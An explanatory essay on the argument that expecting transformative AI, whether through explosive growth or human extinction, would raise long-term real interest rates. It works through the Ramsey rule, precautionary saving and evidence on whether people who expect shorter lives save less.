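# The consumption-smoothing argument that expecting transformative AI would raise real interest rates

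## What does the argument claim, and which economic ideas does it use?

People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save for that time, and people who expect humanity to be extinct by then have none. If investors widely expected artificial intelligence (AI) to bring about either outcome, they would save less, loans would become scarce, and long-term interest rates would rise well above their usual range, which they have not done. *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, makes this argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every task, and EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information.) The post concluded that financial market prices implied AGI was very unlikely within ten years, and did not imply a high probability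 of it even within 30 to 50 years.

### Interest rates and bond prices

A real interest rate measures how much more a lender can buy after being repaid. It is roughly the nominal rate, which is the interest rate in money terms, minus inflation. Suppose someone lends $100 for a year at a nominal rate of 5%, while the price of a loaf of bread rises 3%, from $5.00 to $5.15. The $100 would have bought 20 loaves, and the $105 repaid buys about 20.4, so the real rate is about 2%. Nobody knows inflation in advance, so a lender considering a long loan has to subtract expected inflation.

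Governments borrow by selling bonds, which are tradeable promises of future payments. The simplest kind makes one payment at the end of its life. Its yield is the yearly return to a buyer who pays today's price and holds the bond until it pays. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) gives the yield as V^(−1/h) − 1 for a bond that costs V today and pays 1 after h years. A promise of $100 in thirty years costs about $55 at a yield of 2% and about $23 at 5%. When yields rise, the prices of existing bonds fall, and those of long bonds fall the most. If yields rise from 2% to 5%, a thirty-year bond of this kind loses 58% of its value and a ten-year bond loses 25%.

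Chow and colleagues estimate these losses with a rule of thumb: each percentage-point rise in a bond's yield lowers its price by a percentage equal to its "duration", roughly the average wait for its payments. By that rule, a fund with a duration of 20 years loses 60% when yields rise by three points. They acknowledge that the rule is a straight-line approximation, and it overstates the losses when yields rise a lot. For example, a single payment due in 20 years loses 44% of its value when its yield rises from 2% to 5%.

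Most bonds pay fixed sums of money, so their yields reflect both the real interest rate and expected inflation. An inflation-linked bond's payments rise with prices, so its yield mostly excludes expected inflation. If prices double before the bond matures, the final payment doubles too and still buys the same amount of groceries. The United States has issued such bonds, called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), since 1997. Their yields are close to real interest rates, although they also include some compensation for risk and for the bonds being harder to sell.

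### Why people save

Banks lend the money in savings accounts to borrowers such as home buyers. Saving therefore supplies loans, and the real interest rate is their price. Halperin compares savings to apples in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). A smaller supply of savings raises the interest rate, just as a smaller supply of apples raises the price of apples. The 2023 argument rests on this supply effect, but demand for loans also matters. Companies that borrow tens of billions of dollars to build data centres push rates up too, and Halperin thinks they are probably already doing so.

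The claim that expected riches would reduce that supply depends on marginal utility, the extra wellbeing that a person gets from one more unit of consumption. Economists assume that it falls as consumption rises. Halperin illustrates this with monthly income in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. Going from $100 to $1,000 a month buys basic necessities, while the same $900 on top of a million dollars a month changes almost nothing. Anyone with such preferences gains by moving money from rich years to poor ones to keep their standard of living fairly even, which economists call consumption smoothing. For example, a medical student who expects a surgeon's salary borrows, while a surgeon close to retirement saves.

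A student who expects a surgeon's salary can borrow against it from other people, but the world as a whole has no outside lender. If everyone came to expect such a rise in income at once, everyone would want to borrow at the old interest rate and nobody would want to lend. The rate would have to rise until people were again willing to hold the savings that exist. It could therefore rise a lot without a visible increase in borrowing. The Ramsey rule, the simplest formula for the real rate, gives the size of the rise. Expecting extinction would also raise the rate, because people would have less reason to save. Someone who expects only their own death may still save for their children, but extinction would leave no children to inherit.

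### What counts as transformative AI

The November 2023 draft of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* takes its informal definition of transformative AI from the philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky: AI that changes the human trajectory at least as profoundly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The draft then defines two measurable cases: "aligned" transformative AI, whose goals match human values, causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year, while "unaligned" AI causes human extinction.

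The 30% figure comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation then named Open Philanthropy. It is ten times the roughly 3% a year that the world economy has averaged since 1900. Davidson takes another tenfold increase seriously partly because growth has risen tenfold before. In the historical series he uses, yearly growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the early data are very uncertain. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in a little over twenty years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three. Davidson's companion article, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the difference with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

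No country has sustained growth near that pace for long. China averaged about 10% a year over three decades of reform, which Halperin cites as a remarkable case. Davidson lists how far such growth would exceed anything yet observed among the objections to his own scenario, and in 2021 he put the probability of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. Chow and colleagues treat the threshold as a rough benchmark. The exact number matters little for their purpose, because even 15% growth would be far beyond anything bond investors have had to price.

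The definition refers to total world output, but consumption smoothing depends on consumption per person and on whose consumption grows. Its two cases also leave out many possible outcomes. AI that raised growth from 3% to 5% would be extraordinary by the standards of the last century, but Halperin says it would be hard to detect in interest rates. AI that left most people alive but poorer would give them a reason to save more, which would lower rates.

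### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. If people expect very fast growth or extinction, they want to save less.
2. When people want to save less, long-term real interest rates rise.
3. Bond markets reflect the expectations of well-informed investors.
4. Long-term real interest rates are not high.
5. So markets do not expect transformative AI soon.

Several questions bear on premise 1, about saving. Why would growth reduce saving, and do people who expect shorter lives in fact save less? How willing are people to shift consumption over time, and what can we learn from the long dispute over climate discounting about choosing a number for that willingness? People might also become much richer while an extra dollar stays valuable to them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) restates the argument but objects that "economic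 growth" is not really one thing.

Premise 2, the step from saving to interest rates, can be checked against history by asking whether high growth expectations have gone with high real rates, and whether the same model explains ordinary interest rates and stock returns. Theorists also dispute this step. An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The argument can also be weakened by uncertainty, because people may save more as a precaution if AI makes future consumption harder to predict. Andrews and Farboodi credit this point to Chow and colleagues themselves.

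Premise 3 relies on the efficient market hypothesis. If a bond were plainly overpriced, investors could profit by selling it, and their selling would lower the price. One illustration dates from 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% after hydrogen bomb tests were announced, while shares in producers of radioactive metals were flat. He inferred that the bomb used lithium, and his employer, the defence think tank RAND, suppressed the paper. Halperin now calls this a "cutesy" anecdote that deserves little weight. He also concedes that markets are worse at forecasting thirty years ahead, which the anecdote does not test. The harder questions are who sets the interest rate when investors disagree and cannot borrow freely, and how bond yields have moved when companies released new AI models.

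Checking premise 4 takes more than looking up bond yields. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in March 2026 Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. But a bond yield is not quite an expected future real rate, and whether a rate counts as "high" depends on what rate a given AI timeline would imply. Even if all four premises hold, step 5 is a statement about markets, and what it implies about the arrival of AI is a separate question.

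Chow and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument when they discuss efficient markets. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that a test of whether prices are correct is always also a test of the model used to define the correct price. A low interest rate is therefore evidence that at least one of three assumptions is false: that investors expect transformative AI, that they price it in, and that the consumption-smoothing model describes how they do so. Low rates are evidence against an expectation of transformative AI, but high rates would be weak evidence for it, because central banks, inflation and risk also move rates. Chow and colleagues applied this caution to the two-percentage-point rise in real rates during 2022, which they attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

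They saw two possible explanations for the low rates. Either markets are right and transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come and rates are too low. Someone convinced of the second explanation should borrow cheaply now or bet on rising rates, and they guessed that about $1 trillion was at stake in American government bonds alone. They leaned towards trusting the market. They called the argument the best available "outside view" of AI timelines, a forecast that does not depend on a detailed account of the technology, but advised readers to treat it as one model among several. Halperin held a similar view in March 2026. He thought a rapid acceleration was quite possible in the long run, and that markets were ruling it out for the next five or ten years, perhaps even twenty.

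### Why interest rates and not stock prices

In an appendix to the forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain why they look at real interest rates, rather than the shares of chipmakers and technology companies, to judge what the market expects from AI. Their main reason is that the prospect of either transformative outcome, fast growth or extinction, would raise real interest rates, but the two push share prices in opposite directions. Fast growth might make companies more valuable and extinction would make them worthless, so if the market expected a mixture of the two, share prices could be high or low.

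Share prices are hard to interpret even if extinction is set aside. The company that builds transformative AI might not be publicly listed, as OpenAI was not in 2023. It might have promised to cap its profits, or a government might seize it. Growth also has an ambiguous effect on share prices, because a share is worth its future profits discounted at the interest rate, and growth can raise both the profits and the rate. A company that pays $4 a year forever is worth $100 at a rate of 4%. If AI doubles the payment to $8 but raises the rate to 10%, the company's value falls to $80.

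Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, a measure of how readily people shift consumption over time when interest rates change. If it is below one, rates rise by more than growth does and share prices fall relative to profits. (Both 2023 texts print this condition the wrong way round, although the draft's own example, an elasticity of 0.1 at which stocks fall strongly, fits the correct version.)

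Andrews and Farboodi prefer bonds for a related reason. The payment on a safe bond is fixed, so its price changes only when investors change how they value future money. A share price can also change because investors expect different profits, and the price alone isn't enough to tell the two causes apart. Halperin adds that wages, which advanced AI might lower, are a poor forecasting tool because they would fall only once the technology was available.

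The appendix went too far in calling the attempt to extract AI expectations from stocks "simply futile". One commenter replied that semiconductor companies are mostly public, are hard for private rivals to displace, and should gain relative to other shares if investors come to expect fast growth. Nvidia's share price has since risen enormously. In the later interview, Halperin said that stocks may be informative but require extra assumptions, and he suggested using Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to check whether AI explains a rise in rates. Checking rates against these stocks works only for the aligned case.

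### From forum post to working paper

The idea came out of a debate between Halperin and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded an AI-focused hedge fund. The informal post, which appeared about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, plotted real interest rates against later growth in four countries, fed published AI forecasts into a simple model, and advised readers on how to bet.

The November 2023 draft turned the post into an academic paper and dropped its betting advice. It checked the link between growth and interest rates across several families of economic models, identified cases where the link fails, and added professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. Its conclusion was also more modest. The post had stated what markets were forecasting, whereas the draft called real rates "a promising framework for forecasting AI timelines". A section meant to establish cause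 and effect using patent data was unfinished.

By December 2024, "real interest rates" had replaced "asset pricing" in the title. The abstract of that version, which the blog Climateer Investing reposted as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), covers only long-term real rates and says that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" them to rise. Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 revision. They describe its cross-country finding as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth, and note that its appendix covers models in which AI could speed up growth while real yields stay flat or fall.

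## Why would expected fast growth raise interest rates?

The link between growth and interest rates comes from the Euler equation, which holds when a saver gains nothing by moving a unit of consumption between today and a later date. The Ramsey rule is the simplest form of this equation.

### A saver with two periods

Sims (2026), in *A Two-Period Consumption-Saving Model*, a set of undergraduate lecture slides, starts from a household that lives for two periods, here this year and next. It earns Y₁ this year and Y₂ next year, knows both amounts in advance, and chooses how much to consume in each, C₁ and C₂. It can save or borrow at the real interest rate r. The household has no reason to die with money in the bank, and no lender will let it die in debt, so its consumption and its income must have the same value today:

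C₁ + C₂/(1 + r) = Y₁ + Y₂/(1 + r)

The household's wellbeing over both years is u(C₁) + βu(C₂). The function u gives the wellbeing from each year's consumption, and it flattens as consumption rises because marginal utility falls. The number β, a little below one, is the weight the household puts on next year's wellbeing.

If the household saves one more unit, it gives up u′(C₁), the marginal utility of consumption this year. Next year it has 1 + r more units, each of which adds u′(C₂), and it discounts that gain by β. As long as the gain is bigger than the loss, it should save more, and if the gain is smaller, it should save less. It stops adjusting when the two are equal, which is the Euler equation:

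u′(C₁) = β(1 + r)u′(C₂)

The equation determines how consumption changes between the two years, but how much the household consumes in each year also depends on its budget. Suppose utility is logarithmic, so that marginal utility is 1/C, and β is 1/1.01. At an interest rate of about 3%, a household that earns 100 this year and 102 next year would choose to consume exactly what it earns. If it then learns that next year's income will be 130, it would want to consume about 114 this year at the same rate, and so to borrow about 14.

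One household can borrow to consume more this year, but all households together cannot consume more than the economy produces. Suppose also that nobody can store or invest output. Economists often picture this as fruit that falls from a tree and rots at once, as Schwartzman (2014) does in *How Can Consumption-Based Asset-Pricing Models Explain Low Interest Rates?*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Households in such an economy have to consume 100 this year and 130 next year, so the interest rate has to rise until they no longer want to borrow. The Euler equation gives that rate: 1 + r = 1.01 × 130/100 = 1.313, or about 31%.

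### The Ramsey rule

To get a general formula, economists usually assume isoelastic utility, u(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), which becomes the logarithm when η = 1. Marginal utility is then C^(−η), so each 1% of extra consumption lowers it by about η%. When consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to a half if η is 1 and to a quarter if η is 2. Using the same η at every level of consumption is a strong assumption for a world that might become hundreds of times richer, because new goods or changing habits could keep marginal utility high.

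The weight β combines two reasons to care less about next year. One is impatience, the pure rate of time preference ρ. The other is the extinction hazard λ, the yearly probability that nobody will be alive to consume. With both written out, the Euler equation becomes

(1 + r)(1 − λ) = (1 + ρ)(C₂/C₁)^η

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the Ramsey rule, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person:

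r = ρ + λ + ηg

The rule is exact if every rate compounds continuously and a close approximation otherwise, which is why the fruit economy's rate was 31.3% rather than 31%. The parameter η is the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS). If people strongly dislike uneven consumption, η is high, and only a high interest rate will keep them from borrowing against fast expected growth.

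The two 2023 texts by Chow and colleagues use σ for different things. In the forum post, r = ρ + σg, so σ is η. In the academic draft, r = ρ + g/σ, so σ is the EIS. If σ = 2, growth of 30% adds 60 percentage points to the interest rate under the post's formula but 15 under the draft's, so using one text's value in the other's formula would give the wrong rate. In both texts, ρ also includes λ.

The post's example sets η to 1 and ρ to 1%, with no risk of extinction. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 1 + 2 = 3%, and growth of 30% gives 1 + 30 = 31%. Real rates in the post's historical data never rose above 5%. The size of the jump depends on η, and estimates of η differ widely. Schwartzman calculates that with η at 10, a slowdown in growth from 2% to 1% would lower the interest rate from 1% to −9%.

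For a bond that pays in thirty years, g is the average growth rate over those thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi write the price of a safe bond as the expected value of the stochastic discount factor, the weight that turns a future payment into a price today. If growth is certain, that weight depends only on the ratio of consumption in the final year to consumption now. Suppose growth is 2% for twenty years and then 30% for ten. Growth over the thirty years averages 11.3%, so the thirty-year yield is 12.3%, while the twenty-year yield stays at 3%. A gradual acceleration to the same consumption in year thirty would give the same thirty-year yield. The forum post could therefore leave aside the dispute over how abruptly AI will take off, although in practice investors would also be unsure of the date.

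### Uncertain growth and precautionary saving

The 31% figure assumes that everyone knows the growth rate in advance. When next year's consumption is uncertain, a saver compares marginal utility today with its average across next year's possible outcomes. That average can be high even if the average outcome is very good.

If η is 2 and ρ is 1%, certain growth of 2% gives an interest rate of about 5%. Suppose people then learn that next year's consumption will be either 60% higher or 20% lower, with equal probability. Expected growth is now 20%, which would give an interest rate of 45% if it were certain. But marginal utility would be 0.39 times today's level in the good outcome and 1.56 times in the bad one. The average is 0.98, barely below today's level, so the interest rate falls to just 3.4% even though expected growth has risen tenfold.

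The bad outcome has more effect on the bond's price because marginal utility is much higher there. *Asset prices*, a graduate textbook chapter by Piazzesi and Schneider, describes the stochastic discount factor as a measure of how hungry people are in each possible future. A safe bond pays the same amount in both outcomes, but buyers want it mainly for the bad one, when they are hungrier. In the example, the bad outcome has a probability of 50% but accounts for 80% of the bond's price. Financial economists call the 80% a risk-neutral probability, because it would give the correct price if investors did not mind risk.

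The forum post uses this idea when it says that the real rate reflects expected growth under risk-neutral probabilities. This is right about the direction of the effect, but putting that growth rate into the Ramsey rule would overcorrect. In the example, expected growth is −4% under the reweighted probabilities, so the Ramsey rule would give a rate of −7% instead of 3.4%.

Economists call the extra saving that uncertainty causes precautionary saving. It requires that marginal utility fall more steeply when people are poor than when they are rich, as it does with isoelastic utility, so that a loss raises marginal utility by more than an equal gain lowers it. The motive can also change without any news about growth, because it varies with both the uncertainty investors face and how much they dislike it, as Pflueger, Siriwardane and Sunderam point out in *Precautionary Savings in Stocks and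 Bonds*.

A common simplification is to assume that consumption growth is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the curve has mean g and variance Var, the Ramsey rule gains one term:

r = ρ + λ + ηg − ½η²Var

(Here g is average growth in logarithms. John Cochrane's *Macro-Finance* uses ordinary percentage growth, and the last term becomes ½η(η + 1)Var. The two versions agree, because variance makes average percentage growth higher than average log growth.)

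In ordinary times the extra term has little effect on the interest rate. Schwartzman puts both the average and the standard deviation of American consumption growth at about 2% a year, so the variance is 0.0004, and with η at 2 the term lowers the rate by 0.08 percentage points. The rate is then 1 + 4 − 0.08, or about 4.9%. If news about AI raised expected growth to 10% and the standard deviation to 30%, the rate would fall to 1 + 20 − 18 = 3%. With a standard deviation of 20%, it would instead rise to 1 + 20 − 8 = 13%.

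For the rate to fall, the variance has to rise by more than 2/η times the rise in growth, which is a demanding condition when growth is very fast. If expected growth goes from 2% to 30% and η is 1, the standard deviation has to reach about 75%, which means roughly a one-in-six chance that consumption falls by more than a third within a year. People would have to think it quite possible that AI will make them much poorer. Doubt about how much richer they will become is not enough, because news that raises consumption in some outcomes and lowers it in none always raises the interest rate, as Chow and colleagues point out in their 2023 draft. For example, an even chance of 2% or 30% growth, with η at 1, gives a rate of 15.5%.

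Uncertainty lowers long-bond yields more when it is about the underlying growth rate than when it is about yearly fluctuations. Good and bad years partly cancel out over three decades, whereas a mistake about the underlying rate compounds. Uncertainty about that rate lowers the annual yield by ½η²Var multiplied by the number of years. Suppose people expect growth to average 10% over the next thirty years, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With η at 2, the thirty-year yield is 1 + 20 − 15 = 6%, only one point above the yield when everyone is certain of 2% growth. So if η is that high, even moderate doubt about a long boom could offset most of its effect on long-bond yields.

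### When people can invest output

In the fruit economy, people cannot shift output from one year to another, so only the interest rate can adjust. The 2023 draft makes the same simplification by assuming that the path of consumption does not adjust. But real economies have capital, such as machines, buildings and power stations. A society that expects to become rich can make more consumer goods today by building fewer factories and not replacing worn-out machines.

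If people learn that growth will accelerate in twenty years, they feel richer and consume more immediately, so investment falls. Today's short-term interest rate barely moves, because it depends on what an extra machine earns now, and the news doesn't change how many machines there are or what they can do. Over the following years, lower investment makes capital scarcer than it would otherwise have been, so each machine earns more and short-term rates rise.

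The interest rate rises slowly at first. In a textbook economy where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, an extra $100 of machinery earns $9 a year and loses $6 to wear, for a return of 3%. If the capital stock were 10% smaller, the return would be about 3.7%, and if it were 30% smaller, about 5.4%. The large rise comes when growth actually accelerates. Once growth has settled at its new pace, the Ramsey rule again gives the interest rate.

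Long-term yields rise much earlier than short-term rates. A thirty-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the thirty years, plus a term premium for risk, so it rises on the day of the news even though the overnight rate does not. In an economy with capital, the rise is usually smaller than in the fruit economy, where output is fixed, because people already consume more today, which narrows the gap between present and future consumption. But the rise affects more bonds. News that growth will accelerate in twenty years raises the yield on a fifteen-year bond in an economy with capital, but not in the fruit economy.

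This argument assumes that people want to spend some of their future wealth early. If they are very willing to shift consumption over time, with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution well above one, they may instead invest more in advance to profit from the high returns to come. Short-term rates could then fall before they rise.

The link between growth and interest rates holds even if people don't plan for the distant future. The draft also considers an economy with capital in which each generation lives for two periods and has logarithmic utility. The interest rate there is ρ + g plus a term that depends on population growth and capital's share of income, so an extra percentage point of growth still adds a percentage point to the rate.

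Firms' demand for capital pushes rates in the same direction. Good news about future productivity raises the return that firms expect from new capital, so they want to borrow and build. If households want to consume more while firms want to invest more, today's output cannot satisfy both, and today's interest rate has to rise. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the introductory version of the theory leaves this effect out because the supply of savings alone determines the long-run rate. In that version, households eventually supply as much saving as firms want at a rate of ρ + ηg, so extra demand increases the capital stock without permanently raising the rate. Real savers need a higher rate to save that much more, so strong demand for capital raises rates too.

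Good news can also lead firms to delay investment, according to a 2007 paper by the economist Raj Chetty that Andrews and Farboodi cite. Firms that cannot undo an investment, and do not know how well it will pay, may wait to learn more. Their demand for loans then falls for a while, and interest rates can fall with it.

### Why high policy rates slow growth

High interest rates can accompany fast growth, even though central banks raise rates to slow the economy. A central bank's rate increase affects growth in the short run, while the consumption-smoothing argument is about how expected growth affects rates over the long run.

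A central bank controls a short-term nominal rate, and raising it also raises the real rate because firms change their prices and wages only from time to time. If all prices and wages adjusted immediately, inflation would rise by as much as the nominal rate and the real rate would stay the same. Suppose η is 1, ρ is 1% and consumption normally grows by 2% a year, and the central bank raises the real rate from 3% to 5% for one year. The Euler equation then requires consumption to grow by 4% that year. If people still plan to consume the same amount next year, they must consume about 2% less today, and the extra growth is the recovery from that drop.

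The natural rate of interest is the real rate that would prevail if prices and wages adjusted freely. According to Schwartzman, policy restrains the economy when the actual real rate is above the natural rate and stimulates it when the actual rate is below. If everyone expected 30% growth and the natural rate were 31%, a real policy rate of 10% would be extremely loose. But nobody can observe the natural rate directly. Writing in 2014, after years of very low rates, Schwartzman asked whether central bank policy explained them or whether slower-moving forces had lowered the natural rate itself.

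Over ten or thirty years, prices and wages have time to adjust, so expected growth affects real rates more than central bank policy does. The 2023 draft therefore looks at long-term yields for evidence of growth expectations. Comparing short-term rates with growth over the following year would mix the effects of policy and expectations, and could show high rates preceding slow growth even if expectations of fast growth raise long-term rates.

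## Would a risk of human extinction raise interest rates, and do people who expect shorter lives save less?

Transformative AI could raise interest rates in two ways, through fast growth and through the extinction hazard λ. The Ramsey rule adds λ directly to the real rate, so each percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises the rate by about one percentage point. If people believe that humanity has a 2% chance of dying out each year, the 3% rate from the earlier example (η of 1, ρ of 1% and growth of 2%) rises to about 5%.

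Someone who lends $100 for a year gives up $100 of consumption for certain, but has only a 98% chance of being alive to spend the repayment. The extra two points make up for that risk and no more. If extinction counts as a total loss, the lender still earns about 3% on average. A bank charges an unreliable borrower a higher rate for the same reason. With extinction, though, borrowers also see a 2% chance that they will never have to repay, so they are willing to pay the higher rate. (The 2023 draft calls the matching symbol in its Euler equation the probability of death, but the equation works only if the symbol is the probability of survival.)

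The Ramsey rule does not multiply the extinction risk λ by η, so the effect of that risk on interest rates does not depend on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. The effect also remains in some cases where the growth effect disappears. Chow and colleagues describe two such cases in their draft: people might care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or new goods might keep marginal utility high however rich people become. In either case, fast growth would leave interest rates unchanged, but the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

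But the extinction effect is much smaller than the growth effect. Forecasters usually give a probability of extinction by some date, not a yearly hazard. If that probability is P over h years, the yield on an h-year bond rises by −ln(1 − P)/h. A hazard of 2% a year adds up to a 45% chance of extinction within thirty years, far more than most forecasters expect. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine learning researcher who answered gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from human-level AI. Even if that whole 10% were extinction within thirty years, it would add only 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. Real rates rose by almost six times as much in 2022 alone, for reasons that had little to do with AI. If the whole 10% fell within ten years, the ten-year yield would rise by about one point. By contrast, being certain of 30% annual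 growth adds 28 points when η is 1. Low interest rates are therefore much better evidence against an expectation of explosive growth than against an expectation of moderate extinction risk.

In an economy with capital, short-term rates would again rise only gradually. In the textbook economy where an extra machine returns 3%, the capital stock would have to be about 26% smaller than otherwise for the return to reach 5%. If that took many years, long-term yields would at first rise by less than two percentage points.

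### Disasters that leave survivors

A catastrophe that people survive can have the opposite effect on interest rates. Suppose the 2% yearly risk is of an event that halves everyone's consumption but kills nobody. With η at 1, marginal utility doubles after the event, so a dollar from a safe bond is worth twice as much as in a normal year. On average, the bond's payment is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 1.02 times as much as it would be without the risk. People bid up the bond's price, and the interest rate falls from 3% to about 1%. For extinction, the sum is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, because nobody is left to value the dollar.

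The result also depends on whether the bond still pays after the disaster. The table gives the real rate in each case, to the nearest percentage point.

| Event with a 2% yearly probability | Rate if η = 1 | Rate if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No such risk | 3% | 5% |
| Everyone dies | 5% | 7% |
| Consumption halves, bonds pay in full | 1% | −1% |
| Consumption halves, bonds pay half | 3% | 3% |

In their forum post, Chow and colleagues acknowledge that economists expect survivable disasters to lower real rates through precautionary saving. Most research on catastrophes and asset prices concerns such disasters, because they might explain why stocks have earned more than bonds. Extinction can't explain that gap, because it would make both worthless.

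The distinction makes published forecasts of AI risk hard to use. The question in the 2022 survey covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and disempowered people might still be alive and need money. Suppose the 10% were split evenly between extinction and a future in which consumption falls by half while bonds pay in full. With η at 1, the two effects would cancel, and the risk would not move interest rates. But an AI system that took control might leave people alive and ignore their property rights. Bonds would then be as worthless as in extinction, and their yields would rise beforehand. People who feared this outcome might still save, but in a form they expected to keep, such as stored food.

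### Planning for the worlds in which people survive

Some people object that a sensible saver should ignore the risk of extinction. If humanity dies out, it won't matter how much anyone had saved, and if it survives, people who spent their savings will regret it. On this view, savers should plan as if the world will continue, just as a card player who can win only by drawing an ace should play as if the next card will be one.

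Unlike the card player, a saver loses something by ignoring the other cases, because she also lives through the years before the danger arrives. Suppose she has $2 million to last forty years, earns no interest and is not impatient. She would spend $50,000 a year. Then she learns of a 50% chance that everyone will die in ten years. With logarithmic utility, she does best to spend $80,000 a year for the first ten years and, if the world survives, $40,000 a year for the other thirty. She still plans for survival, but at a lower standard of living, because she is only half as likely to see those later years.

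The objection is stronger as a prediction about behaviour. In this example, if the risk of extinction is 50%, the new plan is worth as much to the saver as 5% or 6% more consumption every year, which is a modest gain. If the risk is 10%, the gain is only about 0.1% of her consumption, or some $50 a year. Few households would change their financial plans for that, especially if they had to pay fees or penalties to withdraw their savings. Chow and colleagues note in the draft that interest rates could still respond if financial markets were forward-looking and consumers were not. But professional investors who bet on extinction would need to collect their winnings while money still had value.

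People who feared extinction might also spend their savings trying to prevent it. That would raise interest rates too, because it would leave less money to lend.

### Evidence from longer and shorter lives

Chow and colleagues searched for research on real interest rates and existential risk and found essentially none. Nobody has a reliable record of how extinction risk has changed over time, so it can't be compared with interest rates. They relied mainly on studies of whether individuals who expect to die sooner save and invest less.

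Economic theory does not settle whether people who expect shorter lives save less. People who expect to live longer may save more because they have a longer old age to pay for, but may save less if they also expect more healthy years of work. Baranov and Kohler tested the question in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* (2018), using data from Malawi, where AIDS had been the main cause of death among adults. The government began to offer free antiretroviral therapy, which slows the disease, at nine clinics in June 2004, and nearly 300 clinics offered it by the end of 2010. The United Nations estimates that eliminating AIDS deaths would add 12.7 years to life expectancy in Malawi.

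Baranov and Kohler used a survey that followed the same people over time to compare households at different distances from a clinic, all within 15 kilometres, before and after HIV treatment arrived. Living half as far away, which was about six kilometres closer for the average respondent, raised the probability of having any savings by 10 percentage points and the schooling of respondents' children by 0.3 years. The results were similar among people without HIV, so the medicine's direct effect on health cannot explain them. People who lived closer also became more optimistic about their own survival, by the equivalent of six extra years of life.

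From these figures, Baranov and Kohler calculate that each extra year of life expectancy raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. An extinction hazard of 2% a year would cut the expected remaining life of someone with fifty years left to about 32 years. At the Malawian rate, that person's saving rate would fall by almost four percentage points. This is a crude extrapolation from poor farming households to the people who hold government bonds, and Baranov and Kohler observed their respondents for at most two years after treatment became available. They also could not rule out that better mental health explained some of the effect. Their study is still the best evidence that people save more when they expect to live longer.

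A second Malawian study offers weaker support than the 2023 texts suggest. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with adults aged 45 and over. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, adults of this age put their chance of living another five years at 46% to 58% on average, when the true figure was 83% to 87%. In randomly chosen villages, the researchers showed people videos about why Malawians now live longer, along with survival statistics for their age and sex. A year later, people in those villages had invested more in tools, seeds, fertiliser and small livestock.

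Chow and colleagues cite this in the draft as evidence that higher life expectancy "directly caused more savings". But the information did not change what people expected for themselves. The published version, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024), reports results for nearly 1,400 respondents. Those who received the information raised their estimate of a healthy stranger's chance of surviving five years by about four percentage points, but raised their estimate of their own chance by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2020 version, the researchers guess that people invested more because they expected others in their household to live longer and benefit from the investment. The published abstract no longer mentions farm investment.

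Other studies concern education, which resembles saving because people give up income now to earn more later. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that lowers life expectancy to around 60. According to Chow and colleagues, they found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, and found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%. Baranov and Kohler's estimate for Malawi is similar, at 0.1 years of schooling for each extra year of life, or a little over 2% of the 4.2-year average among adults over 25.

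Evidence from richer countries on financial saving is more limited. Chow and colleagues cite American survey data from Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), who found that people with pessimistic survival beliefs save a smaller share of their income, even after adjusting for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background. Something else about pessimistic people may explain this correlation. Mitchell, Hurwitz and Sade (2022) instead gave people information about longevity, which changed their beliefs about survival and increased their interest in saving, but they may not actually save more as a result.

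### When heirs and lenders die too

A parent who expects to die young can still save for her children. Suppose she values a dollar left to them 60% as much as a dollar she spends herself. A 2% yearly risk of her own death then raises her discount rate by only 0.8 percentage points, because her children would inherit her savings. A 2% yearly risk of extinction raises it by the full 2 points, because her children would die too. Studies of individual mortality may therefore understate how much people would cut their saving in response to a risk of extinction.

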